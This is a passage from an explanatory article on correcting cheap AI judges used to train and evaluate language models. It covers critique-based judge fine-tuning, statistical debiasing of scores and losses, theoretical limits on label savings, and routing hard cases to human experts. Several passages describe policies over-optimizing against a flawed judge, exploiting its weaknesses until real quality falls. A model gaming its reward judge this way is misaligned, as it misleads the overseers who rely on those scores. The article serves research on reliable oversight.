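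To measure the possible gain, they first had the expert score every output during training. The expert's scores rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. When they trained with the uncorrected cheap judge instead, the expert's scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred steps, the usual pattern of over-optimization. The best version before the fall achieved 8% of the possible gain on stories, or about 3 points, and 39% on plans, or about 7. Finding the best version still required the expert to check the policy every 50 to 100 steps.

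Ye and Benton then tried correcting the judge during training:

1. Train the policy against the cheap judge for 50 steps.
2. Have the expert score about 100 new outputs. If the scores haven't clearly fallen, return to step 1.
3. If they have fallen, stop and collect the expert's written critiques of the policy's latest outputs.
4. Use the critiques to update the judge, then resume training.

At first they updated the judge only by changing its instructions. A strong model compared the expert's critiques of ten outputs with the judge's own, then wrote a rubric to bring the judge's critiques closer to the expert's. They generated 10 or 20 such rubrics at a time and used the three that made the judge agree most with the expert. This recovered about 35% of the possible gain on both tasks, with 50 times fewer expert judgements on stories and 30 times fewer on plans. For plans, that was no better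 than the uncorrected judge. The expert spent most of the work checking for a decline and choosing between rubrics, and little of it writing critiques the judge could use.

Fine-tuning the judge on the critiques worked much better. This version updated the judge at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps, without waiting for quality to fall.

| Task | Critiques before training | Critiques at each update | Possible gain recovered | Saving in expert judgements |
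|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Stories | 3,000 | 1,500 | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer |
| Plans | 3,000 | 1,500 | 100% | 10 times fewer |

"A little" feedback means thousands of critiques. Fine-tuning the story judge on a small number made it agree with the expert less than before. The reported savings imply that direct training on stories took about 150,000 expert judgements, and the fine-tuned version that needed the fewest took about 7,500. If a human expert charged $25 for each, as in the earlier example, the bill would fall from $3.75 million to under $190,000. The delay would also be manageable, because training would pause for critiques only every 500 steps, and a hundred experts who each took half an hour per critique could write 1,500 in one working day.

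The expert's written critiques mattered more than the scores. When Ye and Benton trained a judge to predict only the scores, using as many judgements as in the largest story run, over-optimization began within 200 steps of every update. A judge trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both. Presumably this is because the judge can learn from a score of 62 only that a story is mediocre, but can learn from a critique that the ending contradicts the opening, and then look for the same flaw in other stories.

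The judge also needed feedback on stories from later in the policy's training. The researchers retrained the story policy from scratch against judges saved at different stages. The judge that had learned only from critiques of the untrained policy's stories could not recover the full gain, while the judges from the next two rounds could. All of these judges had agreed with the expert about equally well on early outputs, and the later judges' advantage appeared only after several hundred steps of training. A developer who compared them on a fixed test beforehand would have seen no reason to collect the later rounds of feedback.

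These results probably overstate what human experts could achieve. Claude Opus 4.1's scores for the same story typically varied by four or five points. People often disagree by more than that, and they get tired of writing long critiques. The cheap judge for the research plans was also a Claude model, which may have made the expert's views easier to learn. The study covers two tasks, with one or two runs of each method.

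The expert that supplied the feedback also measured the results, so there was no separate reference judge to reveal faults the expert had missed. When the expert scored every output, training for too long made the outputs lose their variety, and the researchers had to stop the run by hand. A batch of outputs may also contain too few examples of a rare fault to change the judge. If a fault affects one output in a thousand, a batch of 1,500 has a 22% chance of containing no examples, and will usually contain only one or two.

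### Subtracting the judge's average error

If a developer only wants to know how good a model is, there is no need to change the judge. Experts and the judge can both grade a small random sample of answers, and the developer can then subtract the judge's average error from its score on the rest:

corrected score = judge's score on the rest − (judge's score on the sample − experts' score on the sample).

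Suppose experts pass 138 of 200 sampled answers (69%) and the judge passes 156 of the same 200 (78%). The judge's pass rate is nine percentage points too high. If the judge passes 79% of another 10,000 answers, subtracting nine points gives a corrected score of 70%. This estimate is right on average whatever the judge's biases, provided the sample is random and the experts are right.

The gain in precision is modest. The experts' estimate of 69% has a standard error of about 3.3 points. If the judge and the experts agreed on 166 of the 200 answers, the corrected score has a standard error of about 2.9 points, roughly what 260 expert labels alone would give. Giving the judge's part of the formula about two-thirds of its full weight raises this to 300, so the 10,000 AI verdicts add as much information as 100 more expert labels.

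Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how far any such method can go. With unlimited AI verdicts, the expert labels count for at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their actual number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. They proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, ρ² can't exceed one half. Each expert label then counts at most double, which is the source of the limit mentioned earlier.

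Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. At best, the judge catches all ten wrong answers but also marks ten right answers wrong. Half of its objections are then false alarms, ρ² is 0.44, and each expert label counts as 1.8 labels. At worst, the judge passes all 100 answers, including the ten wrong ones, and adds no information. The judge is 90% accurate in both cases, so accuracy alone doesn't tell a developer how many expert labels the judge will save.

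The theorem applies to pass/fail grades, randomly chosen samples, and methods that are right on average. It also assumes that the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model passes. If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, the limit is looser. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each expert label count as much as up to four labels, and one that makes a tenth as many could make it count as much as up to 20. The theorem is therefore not an obstacle when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

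In tests on exam questions and chatbot conversations, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible gain stayed below a factor of two, and often well below it, except when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. They point out that the limit also applies to crowd workers who are less accurate than the model they are grading. The limit concerns evaluation, so it doesn't conflict with the larger savings Ye and Benton found in training.

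Correcting a judge for a well-known bias, such as a preference for long answers, can make it less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examines a set of summaries with human quality scores, in which longer summaries tended to be better, with a correlation of 0.79. Correcting the judge for length made it worse at picking out the best ones. The same correction helped on another dataset, where length was unrelated to quality. A developer who wants to avoid paying experts would still need some trusted labels to tell which situation applies.

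### Correcting the training itself

The same subtraction can be applied to training. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, did this for DPO, which adjusts a policy to reduce a loss, a number that measures how poorly the policy fits the preference labels. They have the AI judge label the trusted pairs as well, and then use

corrected loss = loss on the AI-labelled pairs − (loss on the trusted pairs with AI labels − loss on the trusted pairs with trusted labels).

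If the judge favours long answers, its labels bias the policy towards longer answers through the first term. The term in brackets estimates this effect and removes it. The trusted pairs may contain different kinds of answers from the AI-labelled pairs, so the method gives more weight to trusted pairs that resemble the AI-labelled ones.

The table shows how often the trained policies beat a fixed set of comparison texts when a fifth of the labels were trusted. The last column shows the result when all the labels were trusted.

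| Task | Both kinds of label, no correction | With correction | All labels trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap. On summaries, it also achieved similar results with about a third as many trusted labels. The corrected policy won 73.4% of comparisons with a tenth of the labels trusted, while an uncorrected policy won 72.5% with three-tenths trusted. When a second AI judge that had played no part in the training made the comparisons, the win rates were 72.5% and 72.9%, respectively.

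No people supplied labels for this experiment. Claude Haiku 5.5 provided the trusted labels for summaries and dialogue, and also judged the results in the table for those tasks. Xia and colleagues built the biases into the cheap judges, so biases that arise naturally may be harder to remove. The trusted pairs for DPO were fixed before training began. If the policy later learns to exploit a weakness in the judge that doesn't show up in those pairs, the correction won't cover it.

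With few trusted labels, the correction has another weakness, because the estimate of the judge's error is itself noisy. *ABC-Align*, by Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), shows that if a correction must be right on average, this noise sets a minimum error that extra cheap labels can't normally reduce. Their solution is to apply only a share *a* of the correction. When cheap labels are plentiful, the best share is

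*a* = *B*² / (*B*² + *S*/*n*),

where *B* is the size of the cheap labels' systematic error, *n* is the number of trusted labels and *S*/*n* is the noise in the correction. If *B*² is 0.01 and *S* is 1, the best share is 20% with 25 trusted labels, 50% with 100, and 99% with 10,000. So a developer with only a few trusted labels does better to accept part of the judge's bias. This is the same trade-off as in the crossover formula, where biased labels beat accurate ones at small budgets.

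Frankel and colleagues adjusted the share automatically during training. In one test, they trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and measured how often it favoured the better of two answers. With 5% of the labels trusted, the model trained with their method was right 72% of the time. Always applying a correction that is right on average gave 69%, mixing the labels without a correction gave 67%, and using only the trusted labels gave 64%. Even with 30% of the labels trusted, training on those alone reached only 68%. But they made the cheap labels by reversing a random tenth of the correct ones, and random errors are the easiest kind to overcome.

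They also trained reward models using real, biased judges, and their method beat the next best by three to seven percentage points. Even a judge that agreed with people only 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss, seemed to raise accuracy from 66% with trusted labels alone to 71%. This is hard to explain, because such labels can hardly have taught the model what people prefer. Some of the improvement probably came from another effect of the method on training.

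Trusted labels can be true answers or cheaper comparisons. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a budget between the two when AI labels are free. In its example, two models each rate how risky a social media post is. A moderator can either quickly say which rating seems closer or investigate to establish the true risk.

They proved that a developer must buy some true answers. Without them, the final estimate can stay wrong no matter how many comparisons the developer buys. If a post's true risk is 30 and the models rate it 50 and 60, a moderator who correctly picks 50 as the closer rating doesn't reveal that both are too high. Whether comparisons are worth adding depends on how much information they provide for their price. The proof is about estimating a quantity, not training a model, but it suggests that experts who only choose between two AI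 outputs may not correct the faults both outputs share.

### Sending some cases to people

A developer can also leave the judge unchanged and send the cases it handles badly to people. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system to identify those cases. They used MultiPref, the dataset of about 10,000 pairs described earlier, and gave each pair both human and AI labels. They then trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform with a given mix of human and AI labels, and chose the mix with the best predicted performance.

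Reward models trained on these mixtures scored 7–13% better on RewardBench than ones trained on only human or only AI labels. They did 2–3% better on other benchmarks, where they had to pick the best of several answers. The smaller figure is probably the better guide, because Liu and colleagues found that gains on RewardBench often don't carry over to other tests. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

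A simpler approach is to send people the cases where the judge is least confident, as Google DeepMind's researchers did when checking facts, but this misses the judge's confident errors. Choosing by type of prompt can in principle catch these errors, because people can review a whole category even when the judge is confident. The system still has to learn from past human labels which categories need human review, so it offers little protection against a new kind of failure.

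The second opinion can also come from a stronger AI judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, proposed using one only when the reward model is uncertain, because strong judges handle unfamiliar outputs better but need much more computing. This saves computing compared with always using the strong judge, but it won't help with errors that both judges share.

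Routing corrects only the labels that experts review. Suppose an AI judge labels 100,000 pairs and gets 10,000 wrong, and the developer sends 2,000 pairs to experts at $25 each. If the judge got half of those wrong, the experts fix 1,000 errors for $50,000 and leave 9,000. If they also explain their decisions, the developer can use the explanations to fine-tune the judge, which might fix some of the remaining errors.

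The developer would still need a separate random sample to measure the judge's error. The judge is wrong on half of the routed pairs but only a tenth of all pairs, so subtracting its error rate on the routed pairs would correct far too much. Difficult cases also aren't necessarily the best ones to learn from. When Ye and Benton chose examples for the judge's instructions, picking outputs on which its scores varied most, or differed most from the expert's, worked no better than picking at random.

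### Fewer and more expensive labels

All these methods keep the cheap judge because training seems to need more labels than experts could supply. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris suggests that this may change if larger models learn more from each label in reinforcement learning. The best way to train very capable models might then be to use far fewer labels and spend far more on each.

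If 1,000 labels were enough, the $2.5 million from the earlier example would pay for 50 hours of expert work on each one, at $50 an hour. An expert with that much time could search a large code change for a subtle security hole that a half-hour review or a cheap judge might miss.

Limited evidence suggests that larger models need fewer labels. A reader of Shlegeris's post pointed to a study in which larger reinforcement learning models learned from fewer samples. Shlegeris welcomed it but noted that it involved several agents learning together, which is not how developers usually train language models. Mallen and Belrose found that mixing weak and strong labels worked best at intermediate budgets, and that larger models needed fewer strong labels. But their models learned to answer yes/no questions from labelled examples, without reinforcement learning.

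Ye and Benton's results weakly support the same conclusion. With 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 at each update, Haiku 4.5 recovered all of the possible gain and Qwen3-8B about 80%. Haiku 4.5 is the more capable model, but that may not explain the difference, because the two models had different tasks and experts, and Qwen3-8B's training became unstable in later rounds.

Developers now score far more outputs per training step than they did for InstructGPT, but that doesn't show that a run with fewer, better labels would fail. They may score that many just because scoring is cheap.

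Delay would be a harder problem than cost, because a label that takes 50 hours of work can't be produced between two ordinary training steps. The policy would have to learn a lot from each batch of labels to make the wait worthwhile.

If models did learn that efficiently, cheap labels would also be less appealing. Their main advantage is that a developer can buy enough of them for random errors to average out, but a model that needs fewer labels gains less from that. Such a model would probably pick up the judge's systematic errors sooner. Developers might then choose strong labels because they gave better results on ordinary benchmarks, even if nobody was measuring safety.
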